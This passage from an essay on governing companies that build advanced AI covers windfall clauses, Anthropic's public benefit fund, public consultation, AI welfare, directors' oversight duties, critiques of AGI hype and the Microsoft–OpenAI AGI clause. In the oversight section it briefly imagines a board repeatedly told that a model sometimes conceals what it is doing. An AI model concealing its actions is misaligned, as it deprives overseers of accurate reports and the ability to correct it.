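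The company might also sell its AI to a buyer who has not signed the clause. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion, of which the clause would take $2 trillion and leave the shareholders $1 trillion. If they sold it for $2 trillion, the clause would take the same share of the sale price and leave them about $670 billion. They should therefore refuse anything below $3 trillion, and at that price the clause still collects $2 trillion. This argument is less convincing for an early sale, when nobody can prove that the technology will bring in a windfall and the buyer may honestly believe it won't.

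Enforcement is harder, because the company would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. If it owed $488 billion for one year and saw a one in ten chance of avoiding the payment, it could rationally spend almost $49 billion trying. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with broad jurisdiction, making the company pay the other side's legal fees, and giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. They concede that these measures would not be enough if the rule of law broke down. A clause drafted purely as a gift could also be unenforceable. English courts, for example, will not order someone to keep a promise for which they received nothing in return.

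Handing over shares in advance would help, since the recipients would already own their part and nobody would have to extract it later. O'Keefe and colleagues also say shares would address the worry that investors will prefer companies that have not signed. That seems doubtful, because a share is worth what it will eventually pay out, so existing owners give up the same value whether the company hands over cash or stock.

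Many people would rather tax the windfall and let elected governments spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxation may be more legitimate and easier to enforce, and they would let a good enough tax replace the clause. But they argue that a tax mostly benefits the country that collects it, while the clause could pay people anywhere, and that a company can sign a contract without waiting for a political majority. Someone would still have to decide who receives the clause's money, and if the winning company's chief executive did, the clause would add control of a vast charitable fortune to the rewards for reaching AGI first.

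### Profit caps, company funds and open investment

OpenAI's former cap was a stricter version of the windfall clause, which takes only part of a company's profit once the company is huge. The cap gave the nonprofit everything above a fixed return on each investment. If an early investor's $10 million had grown to $3 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received $2 billion. Since OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares in 2025, the nonprofit has gained from all rises in the company's value, even small ones. But investors now keep far more than they would have under the cap in the extreme outcomes it was designed for.

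Shortly before it went public, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would put 5 percent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in its value. The fund received 846.84 million shares (日本時事新聞, *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出*, 2026), worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83. Anthropic says that roughly 20 percent of its stock will go to the public good, counting the co-founders' pledges to give away 80 percent of their wealth, among other commitments.

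The fund already holds a large stake, while a windfall clause might never pay out. But Anthropic owns the fund outright, its board decides what to add, and nobody outside can insist on a payment. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, explain that the fund is a limited-liability company, so it can pay individuals directly, which a charity could not do in the same way. It is also exempt from the rule that American foundations must distribute at least 5 percent of their endowment each year, and from some of their disclosure duties. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor they interviewed, called the plan a commitment to "yet-to-be-specified wider goals".

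Other developers have made looser promises. Elon Musk said he would give one SpaceX share to every child in America, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would own part of the AI-driven economy and pay its returns directly to people. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has suggested governments consider a basic income or shared ownership if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. The OpenAI and Anthropic proposals depend on governments, so they commit the companies to very little.

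In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests letting individuals, pension funds and governments everywhere buy shares in one or more listed companies developing AGI. One country's investors might hold up to 20 percent. The host government would set safety rules but promise not to seize the company or tax its profits away, and the company would have a stronger board than usual. Bostrom says he is not strongly convinced of the idea, and that the present situation already roughly resembles it.

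He gives three reasons for it. Property law is old and well tested, unlike a new institution for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people, including those in rival countries, something to lose if they attacked the project or raced against it. It could also happen in the time available, whereas he doubts that a project run by the United Nations could.

Bostrom also argues that open investment is fairer than nationalisation, although people often assume that nationalisation is more democratic. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans would exclude 95.8 percent of humanity, giving a coefficient of about 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. This shows that a national project can be very exclusive, but the figure for share ownership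 is weak support for open investment, because most people own few shares or none. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks which realistic alternative would give them more, and suggests that charities and governments could buy shares on their behalf.

Critics doubt that any government can make such a promise binding, since its successor can repeal it. Bostrom points to the demand for American government bonds as a sign that investors still trust the country to honour its commitments. The model also faces the moral objection that it would protect the fortunes of founders and early investors who had raised the risk of disaster for everyone. Bostrom answers that it is unfair to punish people afterwards for following the incentives of their time, that blame is a better tool than confiscation, and that his model allows higher taxes as long as they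 stay well below 100 percent.

Wide enough ownership would also help safety. If everyone on Earth owned an equal part of a developer, its shareholders would bear all the damage it did and would have no reason to gamble at others' expense. Stock markets are far from spreading ownership that widely. Anthropic (2026) had sold the public 1.127 billion shares, roughly a fifteenth of the company, when the sale closed in November. Anyone with a suitable brokerage account can now own some of Anthropic, but the buyers cannot outvote the founders, whereas Bostrom's ideal would spread votes as well as profits.

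### What companies have asked the public

In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI", and nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. One winner, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should answer hard personal questions, such as one from a girl considering an abortion. It combined the values behind their answers into a map that a developer could train a model on. OpenAI then set up a small team to carry on the work. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, and had compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The judgments mostly agreed with the document. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and decided against other changes.

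In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic's researchers turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles used in training. About half of its ideas matched those in Anthropic's existing one. The researchers then trained one model on each list. The two models did equally well at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social characteristics, including age and disability.

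That was a research model, which Anthropic never sold. The exercise had little lasting effect on the company's products. For Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic added one principle from it, about respect for the rights of disabled people. Anthropic's own staff, with comments from outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. More recently, the company asked the public for people's hardest questions about AI and promised to show its work as it addresses them.

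These exercises show that ordinary people can produce usable rules for a chatbot, and that a chatbot can follow them without becoming less capable. The OECD says public bodies should consult people only while the answers can still affect the decision. That standard is harder for the companies to meet, because they asked people how a model should talk, but not whether to build a more powerful one, how much risk to accept, or when to release it.

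Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects to that omission. She quotes Sam Altman's view that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it, and replies that nobody elected him to make that choice. She demands control that is representative, transparent and accountable. She cites one poll in which 63 percent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place, and another in which 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

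Polls like these show that the public's attitude to risk differs from the companies', but they are a poor guide to a particular release. Respondents saw no test results and did not have to say which benefits they would give up. A citizens' panel, which hears evidence for several days before it votes, would be a better adviser. It could also help choose a company's board. German law already gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, though the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. The kind of special share that lets Anthropic's trust elect directors could let a panel chosen by lot elect one or two. Panel members would have to keep secrets, as jurors do, and would need their own expert staff.

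### AI systems that may have interests

Some philosophers think the interests of a company's own AI systems may one day count too. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon have morally relevant interests, and that companies should prepare now. It does not claim that any existing system is conscious.

There are two arguments that AI systems might deserve moral concern. The first is that anything with conscious experiences that feel good or bad deserves such concern, and according to some leading theories, consciousness depends on how a system processes information. One of these theories links consciousness to a "global workspace", which makes information from one part of a mind available to all the others, and engineers could build that into software. The second argument is based on agency. A system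 that sets goals, makes plans and reflects on its own reasons might have interests that could be frustrated, even if it felt nothing. Developers are already trying to build systems that plan and pursue goals over long periods.

A critic can reject either route, for example by claiming that only living bodies can be conscious. Long, Sebo and colleagues reply that no one can justifiably be certain of that. A company may run millions of copies of one model, so if it were wrong about the model's interests, it would repeat the mistake with every copy.

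"Taking AI Welfare Seriously" makes modest requests of companies. A company should acknowledge that AI welfare is a serious question, and not train its models to flatly deny that they could be conscious. It should check its systems for features that are important in theories of consciousness and agency. A model's own answers are weak evidence, because a system trained on human writing will produce talk of feelings whether or not it has any. The company should also prepare policies for treating its systems with an appropriate level of concern, and put a named person in charge of the work.

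Butlin and Lappas, in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), add limits on research. They argue that an organisation should try to create conscious AI only if doing so would substantially help people understand such systems or prevent their mistreatment, and only with effective controls on suffering. It should proceed in stages, consult outside experts, share its findings unless they would help irresponsible developers, and avoid overconfident public claims for or against AI consciousness. They also address these principles to ordinary developers, who might create a conscious system by accident.

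Anthropic has done the most. It hired Kyle Fish, a co-author of *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, to work on the question in 2024 and announced a research programme on "model welfare" in April 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 the following month with a welfare assessment, which found that the model tended to avoid harmful tasks when testers let it choose. In August 2025 it gave two models the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. That November it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. Its 2026 constitution describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. OpenAI has taken a smaller step by instructing its models, in its Model Spec, not to make confident claims either way about their own consciousness.

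Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Microsoft's consumer AI business, called this kind of work "both premature, and frankly dangerous" in an August 2025 essay. He sees no evidence that today's models are conscious, but he fears that people will believe they are, become attached to chatbots and campaign for their rights, drawing attention away from humans and animals, whose interests are not in doubt. He wants companies to build AI that doesn't seem conscious.

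His worry about users is reasonable, and a company that advertised its chatbot's feelings would deserve the criticism. But an assessment published in a technical document is unlikely to mislead many people, and storing a retired model's weights costs a large developer almost nothing. The objection that such measures are premature is stronger when they require giving up something important, such as a safety test that might distress the model.

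Safety could also suffer, because developers test models by deceiving them, monitor them constantly, and retrain or shut them down when they misbehave, all of which would be serious wrongs against a person. The company would also be speaking for the model's interests while earning money from the model's work. An executive who did not want to switch off a profitable system could cite its welfare as a reason to keep it running.

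## Relying on ordinary company law and accountability to investors

Defenders of ordinary company law can accept that AGI might do enormous damage without agreeing that companies need a new ethics to deal with it. In their view, directors should make money for investors, obey the law and monitor the company's risks, while lawmakers should protect everyone else with rules that bind every company.

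The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known argument for this view. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) he argued that a business's one social responsibility is to increase its profits while staying "within the rules of the game". In a 1970 essay he added that an executive who gives up profit for a public cause is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding alone how to spend the money. If OpenAI's safety committee held back a model that could have sped up drug research, both patients and shareholders would lose, and neither group could vote out the committee's members.

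Investors can also measure profit. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991) that a manager who must serve both shareholders and the community answers to neither, because he can excuse any failure towards one by pointing to his duty to the other.

The weak point of this approach is limited liability, which lets shareholders keep all the gain from a dangerous release while bearing only part of the loss. Defenders would leave investors in charge of the board and fix the problem with outside rules that make companies pay for the damage they do or insure against it.

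### Why guardians might do too much

The most detailed case against mission guardians comes from two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.)

Fried and Reiter start from the fact that a mission is open-ended. A company can pay its directors in shares so that they gain when investors do, but nobody can measure "benefit to humanity" well enough to pay a bonus for it. The mission's guardians therefore have no financial reason to pursue it well. They also choose their own successors instead of standing for election by investors, which is why Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". A guardian who makes a bad mistake doesn't lose any pay or have to leave the position.

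Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little, giving way because the company needs investors' money, its founder is hard to replace and its employees own shares. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen, but argue that the same freedom also allows guardians to do too much. Guardians may take a drastic step that costs investors a lot of money and also defeats the mission. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble" and name the risk of it after an ice cream company.

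### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and said they ran it for people as well as profit. By 1999 its shares had lost almost half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To secure the purchase, Unilever agreed that it would appoint the chief executive and control finance and operations, while an independent board of 11 would protect the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Nine of those directors would choose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them even though it owned the whole company.

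For two decades the directors and Unilever kept their quarrels private, and the directors seem to have won some of them. They say they stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after its chief executive proposed doing so in 2008.

The arrangement broke down over Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s, including in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair of the independent board in 2018, wanted sales in those territories to end. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", a statement the directors publicly disowned. Israeli law forbids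 companies to refuse customers because of their location, so Fried and Reiter believe that leaving the territories meant leaving Israel altogether. They also think the directors exceeded their powers, because the founding documents tied them to the company's historical mission, mostly matters such as sustainable farming, and required that mission to be nonpartisan.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Zinger and some of Unilever's shareholders sued. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of its market value very quickly, and Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. Both figures probably overstate what the boycott cost. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the news story that Fried and Reiter cite for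 the $10 billion drop attributed it to rising commodity prices.

The directors' attempt to end sales of the ice cream in Israel and the territories helped to make those sales permanent. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones, which let him go on selling there for as long as he liked.

They sued Unilever. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective and to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose with the company's consent. The two sides then fought over which groups would receive the money, and the directors sued again in November 2024. Late in 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The other independent directors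 resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

Fried and Reiter count OpenAI as a second case of double trouble, because its directors put the company at risk by dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, and Altman then returned to run it while most of the directors left.

### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

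Self-appointed guardians also control some large companies without such trouble. A charitable trust holds about 80 percent of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey, and its trustees choose their own successors. The trust exists to support a school, so its trustees have a duty to keep money coming in, which the other shareholders also want. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. The foundation's articles commit it to giving the company a stable basis, which it does simply by keeping control. They also commit it to supporting medical research, diabetes care and humanitarian work, which requires steady dividends.

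Fried and Reiter think neither example should reassure OpenAI's investors, because OpenAI's foundation may have to make the company give up profit. They set aside Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia because those companies have a mission but no outside investors who could lose money as a result.

The distinction is sensible, and it fits their premise that guardians are easier to trust when their success is measured in money. But aligning guardians with investors has a drawback. The OpenAI foundation's 26 percent stake makes a justified shutdown less likely, as well as a reckless one.

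### The investors' kill switch at Anthropic

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design to OpenAI's mainly because it includes a failsafe they call a "kill switch", which lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders rewrite the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

When they wrote in May 2026, Anthropic had not published the size of the required majority. Its seven co-founders seemed to own slightly less than 2 percent of the company each, or almost 14 percent together. If votes matched shares, the founders alone could have protected the trust only if the switch required more than about 86 percent of the votes. (The share sale in November has since changed who holds them.)

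Fried and Reiter also found that Anthropic's charter allowed some decisions to require either the approval of 61 percent of the directors or the consent of a director linked to certain preferred shareholders. The trust's four seats out of seven come to 57 percent, too few to meet that threshold alone. Anthropic had not published the agreement that lists those decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust's directors could take major steps or only block them.

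Fried and Reiter expect the switch to work mainly as a threat, because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will avoid steps that most investors consider unreasonable. Fried told Gioino that the guardians can push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far". He acknowledged that nobody has tested this yet.

They doubt that investors would use the switch if humanity were really in danger, but investors and the public can disagree about what counts as danger. In the earlier example of a developer worth $500 billion, a release with a 1 percent chance of disaster was worth the risk for shareholders but not for the world. Trustees who blocked that release would be serving the trust's purpose, but they would look unreasonable to investors.

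### What three companies can prove

Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind, and they count two failures. If OpenAI's directors had kept their seats in 2023, there would be one failure instead of two. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's had run for two decades before its crisis, longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that such an arrangement might work indefinitely. They don't compare the failure rate with that of ordinary boards, which have also had disasters.

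Both boards may also have failed because the directors did not understand the limits of their power, a cause Fried and Reiter mention only in a footnote about Ben & Jerry's. Unilever could hand the Israeli business to Zinger, and OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave for Microsoft. Guardians with more power might have got what they wanted. The cases are therefore at least as much evidence against giving guardians too little power to carry out their mission as against giving them too much.

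Harm from ice cream is also very different from harm from AGI. Fried and Reiter say this themselves, and they do not claim to know whether society is better off with guardians like OpenAI's. A boycott of ice cream was never going to prevent a catastrophe, so it is natural to treat Unilever's losses as a sign of failure. At an AI developer, investors' losses may be a price worth paying. Guardians who blocked the release in the earlier example would spare the world $50 billion of expected damage at a cost of $10 billion in profit, a net gain of $40 billion. They could then wrongly block four harmless releases, each worth $10 billion in profit, before the world was worse off for having them. (This leaves out what customers lose by waiting for the product.)

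However, guardians who defeat their own mission are a greater danger at a company developing AGI than at an ice cream company. The ice cream company would still sell ice cream, but guardians at an AI developer might drive out its most careful researchers and leave a board that is afraid to intervene.

### The duty of oversight

Directors of an ordinary company owe investors a duty of oversight, often called the Caremark duty after a 1996 Delaware case. As the law professor Pierluigi Matera explains in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), directors can breach it by failing to set up any system that reports risks to them, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, and even gross negligence is not enough.

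Courts look harder at risks that are central to the business. Delaware's Supreme Court made this clear in 2019 in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. The company had sold products contaminated with listeria, three people had died, and shareholders alleged that its board had no system for monitoring food safety. The board of an AI developer that never asked about dangerous abilities could face a similar lawsuit.

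A board that asks about risks but achieves little is much safer from liability. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes the judge who decided Caremark, who called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing hundreds of people, a court let shareholders' claims against Boeing's directors proceed, and the case ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind. In January 2024 a door plug blew out of another 737 MAX in mid-flight because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Shareholders sued the directors again, citing years of reports to the board about safety problems and broken manufacturing rules.

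A Delaware court dismissed the second suit in August 2026. Yim, Cohen and Weiden explain in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the board had two committees on aircraft safety and discussed it at every meeting, though some of the violations continued. The court thought the steady flow of bad news might just show that the reporting system worked, and it left the response to the directors' business judgment. Yim and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 ruling on Regions Bank, whose directors took a year and a half to end illegal practices. The court in that case found it reasonable to infer bad faith because the board seemed to have delayed in order to plan how to replace the income.

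These rulings allow directors to monitor a danger for years without removing it, provided that they do not knowingly let the company break the law. This leaves a large gap for AGI, because the law may not forbid the most dangerous things a developer does. If a board's safety committee reads every quarter that the newest model sometimes conceals what it is doing, discusses the report and lets the work continue, the directors have probably met their duty as long as no law forbids this. Even when shareholders win an oversight case, the money normally goes to the company and not to the people the company hurt.

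*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026. Matera expects courts to apply the existing oversight standard but look at different evidence, since many companies now use AI to decide which problems reach the board. Directors can ignore signs that the software is failing, even though they cannot ignore a warning it never raised. If a bank's system for spotting money laundering suddenly raises half as many alerts while regulators are complaining more, its directors should find out why, and minutes showing that they did would be good evidence of good faith.

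### Strine on applying existing law to AI

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, gives practical advice on a company's use of AI in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), based on developments up to mid-2024. He thinks experience with earlier technologies is a good guide to AI. He wants directors to start by asking how their company uses AI to make money. The directors of a bank that screens loan applications with AI should see the system work from both the customer's and the loan officer's side, and learn what stops it from judging people by race.

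Directors often don't ask such basic questions because they don't want to look ignorant. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, managers protected the company against a fall in its share price with entities whose main asset was Enron shares, so the protection would disappear when Enron needed it. Strine thinks the board would have seen this if it had made someone explain the scheme in plain words. The directors did not ask, even though investors could have voted them out.

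Many companies leave all legal compliance to the board's audit committee, whose members are mostly finance experts. Strine would create a separate committee for the risks of the company's main business, with directors who know the industry. He would also have boards encourage employees to report concerns and replace board members who cannot or will not learn about AI. A company could make these changes within months without adopting a new corporate form.

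But Strine does not think investors' interests will protect the public. He calls it "nonsense" that shareholders profit only after a company has met everyone else's legitimate claims, because shareholders have often kept their gains from products such as tobacco and asbestos while society bore much of the harm. He wants strict liability for AI at first, under which a company pays for the harm its AI causes even if the company was not careless. Companies could later defend themselves by proving that they had used a system shown to be safer than human judgment alone. If a subsidiary could not pay, its parent would have to, and if the parent could not pay either, individual investors would have to.

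That last rule would remove the imbalance in the example of the $500 billion developer. Shareholders who expected to pay for all $5 trillion of damage would refuse to take a 1 percent chance of causing it. In practice, no court could collect that much from them, least of all from pension savers around the world. The rule would therefore work much better for a wrongly refused loan or a car crash than for a catastrophe.

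Strine also identifies a problem with leaving ethics to lawmakers. American companies can spend their shareholders' money on influencing politics, and the technology industry does so to seek weaker rules. A board that answers only to investors has a reason to pay for such lobbying, but Friedman's argument assumes that companies don't write the rules they must follow.

### What guidance asks of adopting companies

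Many boards will decide how much of their company's work to give to a frontier model, though most will never decide whether to release one. *AI Governance Principles for Boards* (2026), from the consulting firm KPMG and the business school INSEAD, sets out five principles for boards, which cover overseeing the company's AI strategy, its choice of technology, the effects on its workforce, the trustworthiness of its systems and the board's own way of working. *AI Governance in the Boardroom* (2025), from the British Institute of Directors, has 12 principles with checklists. The institute recommends that directors know every AI system in use, including tools that employees have adopted without permission, and keep a final veto over any of them. It also recommends an independent review committee with the power to pause a project.

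Neither guide mentions AGI. The Institute of Directors comes closest when it tells boards to ask what they would do if AI made their business model obsolete. KPMG and INSEAD warn that a company may move too slowly and lose its market to competitors. That is a real danger, though KPMG has a financial interest in the warning because it sells advice on adopting AI.

To address dependence on suppliers, KPMG and INSEAD want managers to plan for a supplier failing or being legally barred from serving them, and to consider open standards that make switching easier. The Institute of Directors covers suppliers' ethics, security and data, and asks how the company would cope with a long loss of power or infrastructure, but it does not specifically ask what happens if the company's only AI supplier withdraws. Neither guide helps a board decide how many days the company must be able to run without its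 AI, or how many employees it should keep for that purpose.

Both guides contain little about work that AI agents do from start to finish. KPMG and INSEAD mention agents as "virtual colleagues" and list misaligned agents among the security risks, while the Institute of Directors mostly names them as a type of tool. Both guides rely on people to supervise important decisions. If an insurer's agents settled 6,000 claims a day and a person needed ten minutes to review each one properly, the insurer would need 125 reviewers working eight-hour days to check them all. With ten reviewers, it could check 8 percent. The board would then have to decide which claims to review, what error rate would make the company stop the agents, and who would handle the next day's claims if the agents were stopped.

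It is hard to say how many boards are ready for such decisions. In March 2025 the Institute of Directors surveyed nearly 700 directors and business leaders. Almost two-thirds used AI tools in their own work, and half said their organisation used AI. A quarter were concerned that their organisation had no internal AI policy, strategy or data governance framework. Respondents also named limited expertise among managers and directors as one of the biggest barriers to adoption. The survey is more than a year old and did not measure whether boards could manage a sudden jump in what AI can do.

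## Objections to speculative planning, and the replies

The two guides for boards leave out AGI, and several critics of speculative planning would call that sensible. They think a company that plans for AGI treats a guess as a fact and takes time and money away from real problems.

### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) made the classic version of this criticism in *If and Then*, which is about nanotechnology. He described arguments that start with a possible technology and end with a demand for action now. For example, someone says that if scientists could stop ageing, withholding the treatment would amount to murder. They then argue as though scientists can stop ageing, and anyone who doubts the science seems to be condemning people to death.

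One trick Nordmann identified is to extend a past trend into the future. In 2002 paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through brain implants, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, patients might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 at this rate. Another trick is to reverse the burden of proof. For example, Nick Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption". Nordmann objected that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to start working through its ethics.

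He thought ethical concern was too scarce to waste on "incredible futures". He contrasted speculation about such futures with the response to global warming. The public and politicians first became convinced the trend was real, which required no faith in scientific breakthroughs. They then looked for ways to stop it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

The usual reply is that a large enough harm deserves attention even if unlikely. This reply needs a limit because, as Sarma and colleagues warn, it can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Others have looked for a middle position. De Jong notes that Nordmann himself later accepted, in a paper with Arie Rip, that ethics needs some controlled speculation. The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald accepts speculation as exploratory philosophy but not as applied ethics. On his view, a day spent on scenarios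 may improve directors' thinking but could not by itself justify dismissing half the staff.

Nordmann's comparison with global warming suggests a more useful limit, which is whether a danger extends something people have already measured. A plan for superhuman AI running every company fails this test, but attacks on computer systems pass it, since OpenAI designated its Astra model "Critical" based on what it could do.

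The test still leaves room for mistakes. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a woman who had lost her speech to a nerve disease communicated through an implant at 62 words a minute, more than a third the speed of ordinary conversation. The workshop's date was wrong, but a maker of speech aids would have made a worse mistake by dismissing the idea altogether.

Nordmann was right about the logic, and a company can follow it by making its plans conditional. The hypothetical payroll company, for example, planned to retrain its 400 bookkeepers only if AI outperformed them in two consecutive tests.

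### Hype and the people who gain from it

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, accuses the industry of "deep hype", meaning grand promises about a future so vague and distant that nobody can check them. A company that promises AGI can change what the word means, whereas one that promises a new kind of insulin eventually has to produce it or fail.

The predicted date of AGI can also change. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 percent. In September 2024 Sam Altman expected superintelligence in "a few thousand days". A month later Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI might come as early as 2026, or much later. Shifting predictions keep AGI close enough to attract investors now but too far away for anyone to hold its promoters to a deadline.

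On this view, a company that sets up an AGI committee is helping to advertise the product. Altman has a stake in both the problem and a proposed solution, since he also helped to found Worldcoin, which offers proof of identity for a world full of AI. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

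The philosopher Seth Lazar answers that a claim about what would follow if AI gained some ability cannot plausibly feed hype. But a press office can repeat the claim without the "if". He is more convincing when he adds that shouting "hype" does not refute progress already demonstrated.

The theory of deep hype has another weakness. Belsunces Gonçalves worked from a selection of public statements and counted both calls to regulate AI and calls to leave it alone as ways for the technology elite to gain influence. If both are evidence of hype, it is hard to see what an executive could say that would count against the theory.

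Forecasts can help bring about what they predict. Moore's Law, the observation that chips improve at a steady rate, became a target for the chip industry, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Similarly, a developer that publishes short timelines for AGI may attract the money that makes them come true.

A rough way to tell planning from promotion is by what the plan costs the company. Setting aside money for victims or giving customers the right to leave with their data does little to impress investors, while a glossy report on preparing for superintelligence costs almost nothing and may well raise the share price.

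### Present harms and a board's time

AI systems already wrongly refuse people loans, misidentify suspects and help fraudsters. Critics say that talk of AGI draws attention away from the victims. Such talk may also suit executives, because they can discuss human extinction without admitting liability for harm to specific people.

Lazar replies that reasoning alone cannot settle whether one concern crowds out another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in a study published in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The objection therefore looks weak as a claim about public opinion.

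The objection that speculative planning takes time from other work is stronger in a boardroom. A board that holds six four-hour meetings a year has 24 hours for all its business, and a half-day AGI exercise uses a sixth of them. Lazar also shares part of the critics' worry. In 2023, he and the sociologist Alondra Nelson complained that a narrow focus on the worst outcomes gives no guidance for the more likely futures in which humanity survives but changes irreversibly.

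Much useful preparation helps companies manage both current and future AI. If a bank records every AI decision and names an employee who answers for it, a customer wrongly refused a loan now can get the decision reversed, and the bank will have better control of a much more capable system later. Other measures, such as a standby team that may never be needed, help only in the future. Before approving these, directors should say what current work they will displace.

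### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

AGI is a difficult basis for governance because the term has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how soon they expected it. Microsoft and OpenAI faced the same difficulty with a great deal of money at stake.

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", but Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its later versions. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI by "most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had agreed the year before on a financial test, under which OpenAI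 would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That threshold was measurable but had little to do with intelligence. A very popular chatbot might meet it, while a system that cured diseases would probably fail if the treatments were sold at cost.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then, or in 2030 if that came sooner. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. However, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI had arrived.

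The panel arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but other companies may now get one too. Willison took this to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. In September, Brockman confirmed that no contract still depended on the term AGI, which he called a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

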